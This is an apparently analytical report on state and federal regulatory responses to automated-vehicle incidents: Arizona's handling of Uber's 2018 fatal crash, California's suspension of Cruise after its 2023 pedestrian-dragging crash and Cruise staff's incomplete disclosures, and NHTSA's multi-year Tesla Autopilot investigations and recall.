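| March 19, 2018 | Uber stops testing on public roads in every city where it operates |
| March 26, 2018 | Ducey suspends Uber's testing in Arizona |
| May 2018 | Uber closes its Tempe operation |
| July 2018 | Pennsylvania publishes testing guidance |
| October 11, 2018 | Ducey creates an institute for automated mobility |
| December 20, 2018 | Uber resumes testing, in Pittsburgh |
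| November 19, 2019 | The NTSB adopts its findings and recommendations |
| March 6, 2020 | NHTSA declines to require safety reports from developers |
| 2021 | Arizona's legislature writes much of the governor's March 2018 order into law |

Five days after the crash, before he suspended Uber, Ducey told 12 News that it was a tragedy, but that tragedies also happened daily in cars with human drivers. Later that day the *New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona had been missing their target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo's cars averaged 5,600 miles. Conditions may have differed, so the comparison is imprecise, but the gap is very large.

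The following Monday, Ducey suspended the tests. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure to comply" with his expectation that companies put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). He also described the dashcam footage as "disturbing and alarming" (Splinter, *Former Uber-Loving Governor Bans Their Self-Driving Car Tests After Fatal Crash*). Ducey appealed to an expectation, and Arizona had few specific rules that Uber could have broken.

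The order took no cars off the road, because Uber had already parked them, but it meant that Ducey, rather than Uber, would decide when they could return. If Uber had asked to resume in Tempe, he would have had to decide what the company must show and who would check it. Uber never asked, and it closed the Tempe operation within two months. It returned to public roads in December, in Pennsylvania.

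Ducey acted with very little information, because the NTSB had only begun its investigation and the state had no test data of its own. He knew enough to justify a suspension, which he could lift later, but not enough to say whether other companies testing around Phoenix, such as Waymo, Intel and Cruise, had the same weaknesses. Suspending Uber, the company with the worst public record, may have protected the others' reputations with little harm to the state. That fits the view that host governments act firmly to protect trust in the whole industry. But a government with that aim would also be expected to explain what went wrong and show the public that the danger had passed, and Arizona had no means of checking whether the remaining companies were safe.

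### The rules for everyone else

Ducey had updated Arizona's rules on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. Executive Order 2018-04 allowed police to cite a company for its car's traffic violations, the Arizona Daily Star reported, but it dealt mainly with cars that had nobody inside. Developers of those cars had to acknowledge in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, met registration and insurance requirements, and could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as pulling over, if the system failed. ADOT had no process for verifying these statements, according to the NTSB. Uber never had to submit a statement because its cars always had an operator aboard.

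After the crash, the governor's office told ABC15 that "regulations and guidelines have kept up" with the technology, and that the 2015 order had required an operator behind the wheel of every car, as there was in Tempe. The NTSB, however, found that the order allowed a car to run with nobody inside. Having an operator aboard had not prevented the crash, and Arizona had no rule about how companies should train or supervise operators.

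When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona still had no such rule. The board criticized both the lack of a safety-focused approval process before the crash and the state's "inaction in developing such a process since the crash". Other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one unsupervised operator at 45 mph. Ducey had suspended Uber, but the state had done nothing about automation complacency, a risk for every company testing there.

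The state's main new step was the Institute for Automated Mobility, which Ducey created in October 2018. Its stated tasks included designing a test facility for verifying safety and working out how to investigate accidents, but officials also described it as a way to attract business. Sandra Watson, the head of the state's commerce authority, told the Arizona Daily Star that the state wanted companies to do all such testing in Arizona. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, said the state had not been wrong to allow testing before answering the questions it was now giving the institute. Intel was the only private company that had joined by then. The institute could recommend policies, but Ducey did not give it the job of approving tests.

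Arizona's testing rules stayed the same after the crash even though the state had the legal power to change them. Ducey had set them by executive order in 2015, changed them the same way in March 2018, and signed another order on the subject in October. ADOT could also write rules under the 2015 order. The Department of Energy's later summary, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations*, lists the same power alongside a provision to suspend or revoke a company's permission if it broke the law. ADOT may not have had staff who could judge a safety plan, but the state could have recruited outside experts, as the NTSB later recommended, or used Pennsylvania's much simpler process as a model.

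Arizona officials may also have sincerely believed that permits do little for safety, as the oversight committee had concluded in 2016. The NTSB conceded that nobody had measured whether states with stricter systems had safer testing. Officials expressed both this doubt and a desire to attract companies, and the two motives are hard to separate because they lead to the same policy. Still, officials who only doubted the value of permits would have had less reason to advertise the lack of them. The committee had also reached its conclusion before the crash, without any safety data from the companies. Officials had good reason to reconsider it after a death that the NTSB linked partly to weak state oversight.

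### Pennsylvania's reply to the same crash

Pennsylvania had at least as much reason as Arizona to keep Uber happy, since the company's self-driving division was based in Pittsburgh. The state's transportation department set up a task force on automated vehicles in June 2016 and published voluntary testing guidance in July 2018, four months after Herzberg's death. Task force members told NTSB investigators that the crash and Uber's testing practices had significantly influenced the guidance.

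The influence is clear in the conditions on operators' attention and on staffing above 25 mph. Applicants also had to acknowledge that they met twelve safety criteria and submit either a risk plan or the safety self-assessment that NHTSA had invited developers to write. By November 2019, every company testing in the state was using two operators.

Uber went further than Pennsylvania asked. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop near its headquarters at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car. If the person at the wheel looked away from the road for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on during automated driving, and Uber's own software braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the impact. Uber had also set up a separate safety department. The NTSB thought these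 changes began to address the problems it had found. It is unclear how much Pennsylvania influenced them, because Uber had also commissioned an outside review and was under national scrutiny.

A company could also have ignored Pennsylvania's guidance and tested without a permit. But the state had needed no new statute to write it, and the companies stayed. Arizona could have done much the same. It had appointed its own committee at about the same time as Pennsylvania's task force but let it lapse after two meetings, which weakens the possible defense that Pennsylvania had a two-year head start.

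### NHTSA's reply

In letters dated December 11, 2019, the NTSB (2019) also asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators (recommendations H-19-47 and H-19-48). The board asked for a reply within 90 days.

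NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, replied to the NTSB on March 6, 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). He wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. Until there was one, he considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and he did not think it appropriate to require the reports. He said NHTSA would reconsider the recommendations when there was more understanding and agreement, and he asked the NTSB to record his reply as an acceptable response.

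The lack of agreed measures was a difficulty, and the NTSB acknowledged how hard it would be to find a standard test of whether a system perceives its surroundings well enough. But this objection applies mainly to H-19-48, on evaluating the reports, and is a much weaker reason not to collect them. If every developer had been required to describe how it trained and supervised operators, NHTSA could have compared their answers without judging the software. Officials in Pennsylvania were already reviewing that kind of information and sending applications back for more detail.

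Voluntary reporting had also left large gaps. Board member Jennifer Homendy criticized guidance that used words such as "should" instead of "shall", and saw a "major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that NHTSA wanted to advance the technology "without squelching innovation", but he thought the agency should put safety first and technology second.

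NHTSA had not courted Uber as Arizona had, and Owens gave technical reasons for his decision. Lack of knowledge therefore more plausibly explains the federal refusal than Arizona's inaction, although the agency could have gathered some of that knowledge by requiring the reports. In 2021 the agency began requiring companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. This gave it information after a crash, whereas the NTSB wanted a review before a company started testing. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB was still asking for a requirement that safety-critical information about test systems be available and evaluated.

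### Arizona's rules and the recommendations now

The NTSB made two recommendations to Arizona. Under H-19-49, the state would require an application from any company wanting to test, including a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. Under H-19-50, a group of experts would evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. A spokesman for Ducey said in November 2019 that the state appreciated the board's work and would review the recommendations (KNAU, 2019).

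In 2021 the legislature passed HB 2813, which wrote much of the March 2018 executive order into state law. This made the rules harder for a later governor to undo, but the state had settled on their approach before Herzberg's death. The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) page *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* lists the state's measures. Apart from HB 2813, the laws it lists from 2018 onward allowed for new kinds of vehicle, such as delivery robots and small electric vehicles with nobody aboard. Companies testing in Arizona must follow federal and state law and ADOT's own regulations and policies. The page does not mention any requirement that experts approve a safety plan.

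All four recommendations to Arizona and NHTSA appear to remain open. The NTSB's page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for its recommendations to Uber and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, but none for H-19-47 to H-19-50. NHTSA's own list of open recommendations still included its two in June 2026. By then Waymo's cars were causing problems in several states, and Arizona faced those problems without the review process the NTSB had recommended more than six years earlier.

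## California after the Cruise crash: approval in August, suspension in October

Unlike Arizona in 2018, California had permits that a state agency could suspend and staff whose job was to review self-driving companies. On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging, but that explains at most half of the delay. It also doesn't explain why the CPUC, over the city's objections, had let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour in August.

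### The August vote

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023) reported that the vote followed more than six hours of public comment and that Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against. John Reynolds, who voted in favor, had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 to 2021. Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023) reported that he did not plan to recuse himself.

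The vote mainly changed where and when Cruise could charge for rides. According to the CPUC's announcement (2023), the company could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, but could charge for them only in some areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The added revenue gave Cruise a reason to run more cars.

San Francisco had opposed the application since January. In its first protest, the city counted 92 unplanned stops that people had reported through 911 in the last seven months of 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. By August it had logged almost 600 incidents of driverless cars interfering with traffic, transit or emergency crews, and firefighters had filed 55 written reports. These numbers come from *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Cars had blocked fire stations, driven into emergency scenes and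 run over hoses. City officials called the total "likely a fraction of actual incidents" in their slides for the commissioners, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023).

By its own count, Cruise had to send someone to retrieve a car 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners on August 7 that a fire can double in size in one minute. A month later, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, still treated a 15-minute traffic delay as minor compared with the public benefit.

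The city sought conditions rather than a ban. It wanted Cruise to stay out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours for the time being, add cars in fixed steps, and publish performance data for at least 30 days before each expansion. The CPUC imposed none of these conditions and gave its reasons in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023).

The first reason for the August approval was that the commission's 2020 rules required a company to have a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable plan for protecting passengers, but set no minimum for how well its cars had performed. The commission therefore could not reject Cruise over its record on the street. The second reason was that the DMV judged whether a car could drive safely, so the commission declined to limit hours, area or fleet size.

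The commission also found the city's evidence weak. San Francisco had argued that Cruise's rate of injury crashes was much higher than that of average human drivers, based on four crashes in about 790,000 miles. In three of those crashes the Cruise car had a safety driver aboard, and in three another road user had hit it from behind. Four crashes are also too few to give a reliable rate. On a simple statistical model, they are consistent with anything from about 1.4 to 13 injury crashes per million miles.

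The commission was right about the crash rate, but its reasons for dismissing the street incidents were much weaker. It called the city's reports "anecdotes" and said they were not robust enough to change its decision. But the city had no better data because the commission had never required companies to report unplanned stops. The commission's staff had started work on new reporting rules in May, and the city had asked the commission to wait for them. Reynolds himself said on the day of the vote that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers.

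### The fleet cut a week later

On August 11, the day after the vote, ten driverless cars blocked traffic in the North Beach neighborhood. On August 16, the city asked the commission to put the approval on hold. The next day, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck answering an emergency call, and another hit a private car, according to the county transportation authority's presentation *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (SFCTA, 2023).

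On August 18 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet until officials finished investigating and the company took corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The DMV did not gain the power to order a partial cut until 2026, but it could have suspended the whole permit if Cruise had refused.

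The DMV had Cruise cut its fleet one day after the fire truck crash and eight days after the commission lifted the limits on the company's paid service. The commission was much slower to respond to the city's requests. San Francisco formally applied for a rehearing on September 11, and on October 24 City Attorney David Chiu told KQED that his office had heard nothing back.

When the crash happened on the night of October 2, the DMV was also still open to letting Cruise expand its San Francisco fleet again. The agency's director, Steve Gordon, was due at the company's offices the next day to discuss it.

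### What Cruise knew and what officials saw

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no passengers. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It started moving again with her underneath, and reached 7 mph before stopping again. According to Cruise's later recall notice, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was designed to pull over out of traffic after one.

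The Nissan's driver fled, and police found that driver most at fault. According to Cruise, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving.

Most of what is known about the next day comes from a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired after the suspension. Cruise filed the review with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers went through more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

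At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineer who directed systems integrity, posted in a company chat channel of 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact. Staff received the complete 45-second recording, with nine camera views, at 6:28 a.m., and senior leaders discussed the dragging at a meeting soon afterward. More than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator.

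The leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct their public statement, which did not mention the dragging. Staff kept showing reporters a clip that ended at the moment of impact and telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although the communications team knew by then that this was false.

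Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and answer their questions. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody from Cruise raised it in any of that day's briefings.

| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video froze or cut out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
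| DMV, with the Highway Patrol | The two sides dispute which footage played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | October 13 |
| CPUC | Cruise described the crash by phone without the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | October 19 |
| City transportation, police and fire departments | The video played properly, up to six times, and officials asked about the second movement | Watched it on October 3 |

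The facts became clear at the last meeting after one question. A city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the company's four representatives were seeing the full video for the first time, and one of them described the moment as "a jolt of lightning".

The DMV and Cruise have never agreed on how much of the crash video Cruise showed at the 11:30 a.m. meeting. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped. On the day of the suspension, Cruise said it had shared the full video with its regulators. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told the lawyers that Wood had played the full video, though his internet connection kept failing. A forensic check of his computer did not settle whether he had.

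Some evidence supports Cruise's account. When it showed the DMV a different recording on October 13, an official asked what had happened to the nine-camera view, so the DMV had probably seen at least part of the full video. A Cruise employee reported that a DMV official had privately accepted that it was the same video and complained that nobody had gone over the end of it. Most likely, Cruise started the right video and the officials never saw or noticed its last seconds. They still left without knowing a central fact about the crash, although Cruise's staff had ample opportunity to tell them.

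### Where the 22 days went

The DMV was uninformed for only part of the time. It learned about the car's second movement from another government agency, which Smart Cities Dive, citing Bloomberg, identified as NHTSA. By the evening of October 3, NHTSA had the recording and three city departments had watched it. On October 6, *Forbes* published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. The DMV wrote to Cruise asking for the full video on October 10. The first week's delay therefore happened partly because agencies didn't share what they knew, and the DMV could have asked sooner.

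Cruise caused the next three days of delay. The DMV had set an October 11 deadline for the video, but Cruise's staff worried about the legal consequences of handing it over and asked to present it in person instead. On October 13 they showed a nine-minute recording that left out the camera angles with the clearest view of the impact and the pullover. DMV officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

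The DMV had the video for the remaining 11 days. At a tense meeting on October 16, officials told Cruise that it had misled them and asked why the car had moved. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for another eight days. Uber had parked its cars the morning after the Tempe crash. On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

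The DMV may have needed some of those 11 days to establish the cause and write orders that could survive a challenge. But the California DMV (2023) order on Cruise's testing permit cites a rule requiring immediate suspension when public safety requires it. The danger the order describes, that a car may not respond safely when a person is underneath, was visible in the video on October 13. It would have been safer for the DMV to ask Cruise to pause that day, as it had asked the company to cut its fleet in August.

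Cruise's concealment on October 3 probably delayed the DMV's response, perhaps by ten days, and made it harsher. Cruise's silence became one of the DMV's two main reasons for the suspension. If the company had been open, officials who had just negotiated a smaller fleet, and were discussing a larger one, might have settled for another voluntary cut.

The state's courting of self-driving companies doesn't explain the delay well. Cruise had unusually good access to state government. On October 23 a political consultant for the company learned from an official in the governor's office that the DMV was about to suspend Cruise's permits. The next morning Vogt appealed personally to Gordon, asking whether this was what they wanted "to do for the industry", and his colleagues asked for one more day. The DMV still announced the suspension at 10:28 a.m.

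### The suspension orders

The DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for carrying the public in driverless cars and one for testing them. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept a third permit, for testing with a safety driver. Police could impound any car operated in violation of the orders, and requesting a hearing would not pause the suspension.

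The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers soon afterward. The decision took little independent judgment because, under its 2020 rules, a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its place in the commission's program.

The suspension had no end date. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could return once it had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction. The DMV sent Cruise a list of questions that required it to analyze the root cause, show how it had tested its changes, explain why it had not shared complete data at the start, and hand over everything it gave NHTSA. These conditions were much more demanding than those Arizona set for Uber, and they covered the company's candor as well as its software. Cruise did not get its driverless permits back before General Motors closed the business, so the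 conditions were never fully tested.

The DMV took no action against Waymo. This was easier to defend than Arizona's inaction toward Uber's competitors because, according to the recall, the dragging resulted from how Cruise's software classified a collision. But staff at any company could leave a regulator misinformed, and California was slow to change its general rules to address that problem.

### Did Cruise mean to hide the dragging?

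Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and played it for the city that afternoon, which would make little sense if Cruise had planned to hide the video from the DMV.

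Lawyers working for the company made this finding, based mainly on its employees' memories, and some of the evidence they collected casts some doubt on it. One employee recalled a colleague who had been in the DMV meeting saying "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Others had heard similar remarks secondhand. The lawyers interpreted these remarks as relief after the meeting, not as signs of an earlier plan.

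Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse. Federal rules required them to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers who approved it did not add that detail. On October 10 the paralegal filed a second report, saying there were no updates. After the suspension, one of Cruise's lawyers drafted an explanation for the omission, saying the reports were meant only to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Cruise did not mention the dragging until its third report, on November 3, after General Motors had pressed it to.

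The difference between deceit and disorganization matters less to a regulator than it might to a court, because the DMV was uninformed either way. Cruise had more than 200 people in its emergency chat channel but nobody responsible for making sure that officials understood what had happened. The company accepted the review's conclusions, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. In December 2023 it cut about a quarter of its workforce.

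### Small fines and a large loss

| Action | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC settlement | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal agreement | November 2024 | $500,000 |

In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments (CPUC, *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*, 2023). Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details. Cruise raised its offer, and the commission approved the settlement on June 20, 2024 (Chiem, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*, 2024). Cruise also agreed to give the commission more collision data.

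Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum penalty allowed, but the judge had also mentioned two other sections of the law under which the commission might set a different amount. The commission was also partly responsible for the 15 days, because it had asked Cruise for information on October 5 and given it two weeks to reply. Cruise took the full two weeks. Its written answer described the pullover but did not say that the car had dragged anyone, although the attached video showed the dragging.

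NHTSA's consent order dealt with Cruise's incomplete crash reports, and the criminal case also concerned what the company had told the agency. Lee (2024), in *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*, reported that managers had left out important details when briefing NHTSA. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more forgiving account ten months earlier.

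The three penalties total about $2.1 million, or around 0.02 percent of the roughly $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the suspension alone does not explain Cruise's end. But the suspension took away Cruise's main market, and most of its senior leaders left, including Vogt. An executive deciding whether to tell a regulator bad news would have had far more reason to fear losing the permit than a fine of $7,500 a day.

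### Arizona and Texas

Cruise also ran driverless cars with the same software in Phoenix and Texas, where the California orders did not apply. Those cars kept operating for about two days, until Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, described the pause as an attempt to earn back public trust. On November 2, Cruise filed a recall covering 950 vehicles, with a software update meant to keep a car still after a crash like this one.

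Neither Texas nor Arizona is known to have issued an order against Cruise, before or after the pause. The pause soon removed the need for one, but both states could have learned about the dragging from the press on October 6, almost three weeks before the pause. Texas had few means to respond. A 2017 state law barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles, and the state issued no permit it could suspend. Arizona had more freedom to act. Its governor had suspended Uber in 2018 without relying on any specific rule, though in that case a person had died on an Arizona road.

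In these two states, the company's own decision and a federal recall kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road, while in California the state did so by suspending its permits. When Cruise returned to public roads in 2024, it started in Phoenix, with people at the wheel. It could legally have done the same in San Francisco, where it still had its permit for testing with a safety driver.

### What the August vote says about California's motives

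California's leaders wanted the self-driving industry. Many of the 39 letters supporting Cruise's application came from chambers of commerce and technology groups, which cited economic development among the benefits. WardsAuto reported that Vogt celebrated the approval as a signal that California "prioritizes progress". The same fall, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy automated trucks, though both houses of the legislature had passed it easily.

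This doesn't show that the commission approved Cruise to please the company. Organizations of blind and disabled people also wrote in support, because driverless taxis could give their members independence. Reynolds' old job at Cruise is a fair reason for suspicion, but the other two commissioners in the majority had never worked there. The commission was also applying rules it had adopted in 2020, when driverless taxis were barely operating in the state.

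However, the commission had written those rules and could change them. It acknowledged in the resolution that unplanned stops were hazardous, that minor incidents could be early warnings of serious ones, and that its reporting requirements might not be good enough. It could also modify or suspend the permissions it granted. It still approved the expansion before collecting the data. A commission with no interest in the industry's growth could have made the same choice out of legal caution. But the uncertainty counted against the city, and Cruise got its expansion without having to show that it had solved the problem.

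The vote probably did not cause the October crash. Cruise could already run that car on that street at that hour without charging a fare, and the DMV's cap on the fleet was in force. The city had mostly warned about cars stopping in the wrong place, but this car did its worst damage by moving when it should have stayed still. The conditions San Francisco wanted would have reduced the number of Cruise cars downtown, making it less likely that one would be at the scene, but they would not have exposed the fault.

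The DMV and the CPUC answered to the same state government and heard the same enthusiasm for the technology, but they behaved very differently. The DMV had a clear duty to judge whether the cars were safe, and it acted within a day in August and within 11 days of getting the video in October. The CPUC had left that judgment to the DMV and collected little information of its own, so it had no finding that would have made it stop. The agencies' powers and the facts available to them explain the DMV's pace fairly well but only partly explain the CPUC's leniency, because the CPUC had chosen to go without both the conditions and the data.

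## Tesla Autopilot: why the federal investigations took years

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit, but selling a car with driver assistance doesn't require one. When people died using Tesla's Autopilot, the response therefore fell to NHTSA, which had to build a case that the product was defective while owners kept using it. Seven years and seven months passed between the first death it investigated and a recall. Much of that time was due to the way federal law is designed, and NHTSA was no slower with Tesla than with other carmakers. But the agency had noticed the central problem by 2017 and closed its investigation anyway, and in 2025 it loosened the reporting rules that had helped it make its case.

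### The 2016 death and the first inquiry

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver had set the cruise control to 74 mph less than two minutes earlier. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and found that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered.

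NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 43,781 cars on June 28, 2016, and closed it on January 19, 2017. The agency identified no defect but added that closing the case was not "a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists" (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017).

The investigators mostly asked whether the car had performed as designed. This was fairly easy to settle for the automatic emergency braking. Carmakers had built these systems to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked said theirs would brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a target crossing its path.

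It was harder to decide what Autopilot should do about a driver who stopped watching the road. The car checked for attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. When it detected none for a while, it showed a message. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a louder one 10 seconds after that, then began to slow down five seconds after the second chime. At 74 mph, a car travels about 0.6 miles in those 30 seconds. Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways, but the software let them turn it on anywhere.

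NHTSA also ordered Tesla to describe the misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. The agency concluded that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the risk. A September 2016 update had disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip if a driver ignored the warnings. Mobileye, which made the camera system, said it had warned Tesla before the launch not to let people drive with their hands off the wheel. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate. Investigators evaluated them and still found no defect, according to the Associated Press' *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (2017).

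NHTSA had a legal basis for a different conclusion. A footnote in its report cites a 1975 appeals court decision for the principle that a risk from foreseeable misuse can be a safety defect. The report also describes a distraction of more than seven seconds, like the one in Williston, as "uncommon, but foreseeable". But the agency lacked a pattern of crashes. Tesla had supplied data on a limited number of them under subpoena, and they seemed to have many different causes.

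NHTSA reported that the per-mile rate of crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40 percent after cars received Autopilot's steering feature. But it counted all the miles those cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before the feature arrived. The figure is therefore weak evidence that using Autopilot made driving safer. The agency did not examine the name "Autopilot," though it acknowledged that other governments had raised concerns about it.

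### What 956 crashes showed

NHTSA opened a new investigation on August 13, 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had run into emergency vehicles stopped on highways. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on June 8, 2022.

By the end, the staff had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489 because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

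| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The unintended switch-offs were a case of mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about what the car is doing. A tug on the wheel could turn off Autopilot's steering but leave cruise control on, so the driver might think Autopilot was still steering.

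NHTSA attributed the pattern to a mismatch between Autopilot's control authority, meaning how much of the driving it took over, and its weak checks on the driver. Autopilot had more control authority than rival systems and was easy to turn on, which made drivers more confident in it. Weak checks may be enough in a car that only nudges the wheel occasionally, because its driver still has to drive, but a car that steers itself smoothly for an hour needs much stronger ones. Uber's operator in Tempe had the same problem with a system that nearly always worked.

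The crashes could happen without a malfunction, so in many of the 467 cases Autopilot could have passed the test NHTSA applied in 2017, which was whether the system performed as designed. In the later investigation, the agency judged the design itself and found that it led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

NHTSA spent 794 days, or about 26 months, analyzing the case before it began a series of meetings with Tesla about its concerns on October 16, 2023. Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles 57 days later, on December 12. Analysis therefore took about 93 percent of the time between the opening of the case and the recall. Tesla agreed to a recall quickly once the agency presented its evidence, perhaps because the evidence was strong or because the fix was cheap.

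### Investigating the recall

Tesla delivered the recall remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. About 90 percent of the cars had received it by May 1, 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), and almost 99 percent had by the end of 2025 (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). Few mechanical recalls could reach so many cars so fast, but these figures don't measure whether the update worked.

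The update had five parts:

- an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that steering and cruise control would switch off together
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turned Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models

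The recall did not confine Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla made clear in its recall notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. Tesla conceded only that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the main investigation and opened a recall query on whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the agency had already found 20 crashes of cars with the new software, across all three groups in the original investigation. Twenty crashes cannot show that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy and the agency did not yet know how many miles the updated cars had driven. On May 6, it asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week, in a letter titled *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

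The letter's other concerns were about the remedy itself and did not depend on crash counts. When NHTSA's test center covered the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the one-pull option in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. It had also sent out updates outside the recall for two kinds of crash that NHTSA had raised during the investigation.

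Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that "Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy". The recall system allows this because a manufacturer proposes its own fix, which NHTSA can test afterward. The agency's tests raised doubts only after Tesla had sent the update to most of the cars.

NHTSA is not known to have closed the recall query. If it is still open, it has lasted more than 31 months, compared with a current target of eight months.

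### What companies have to report

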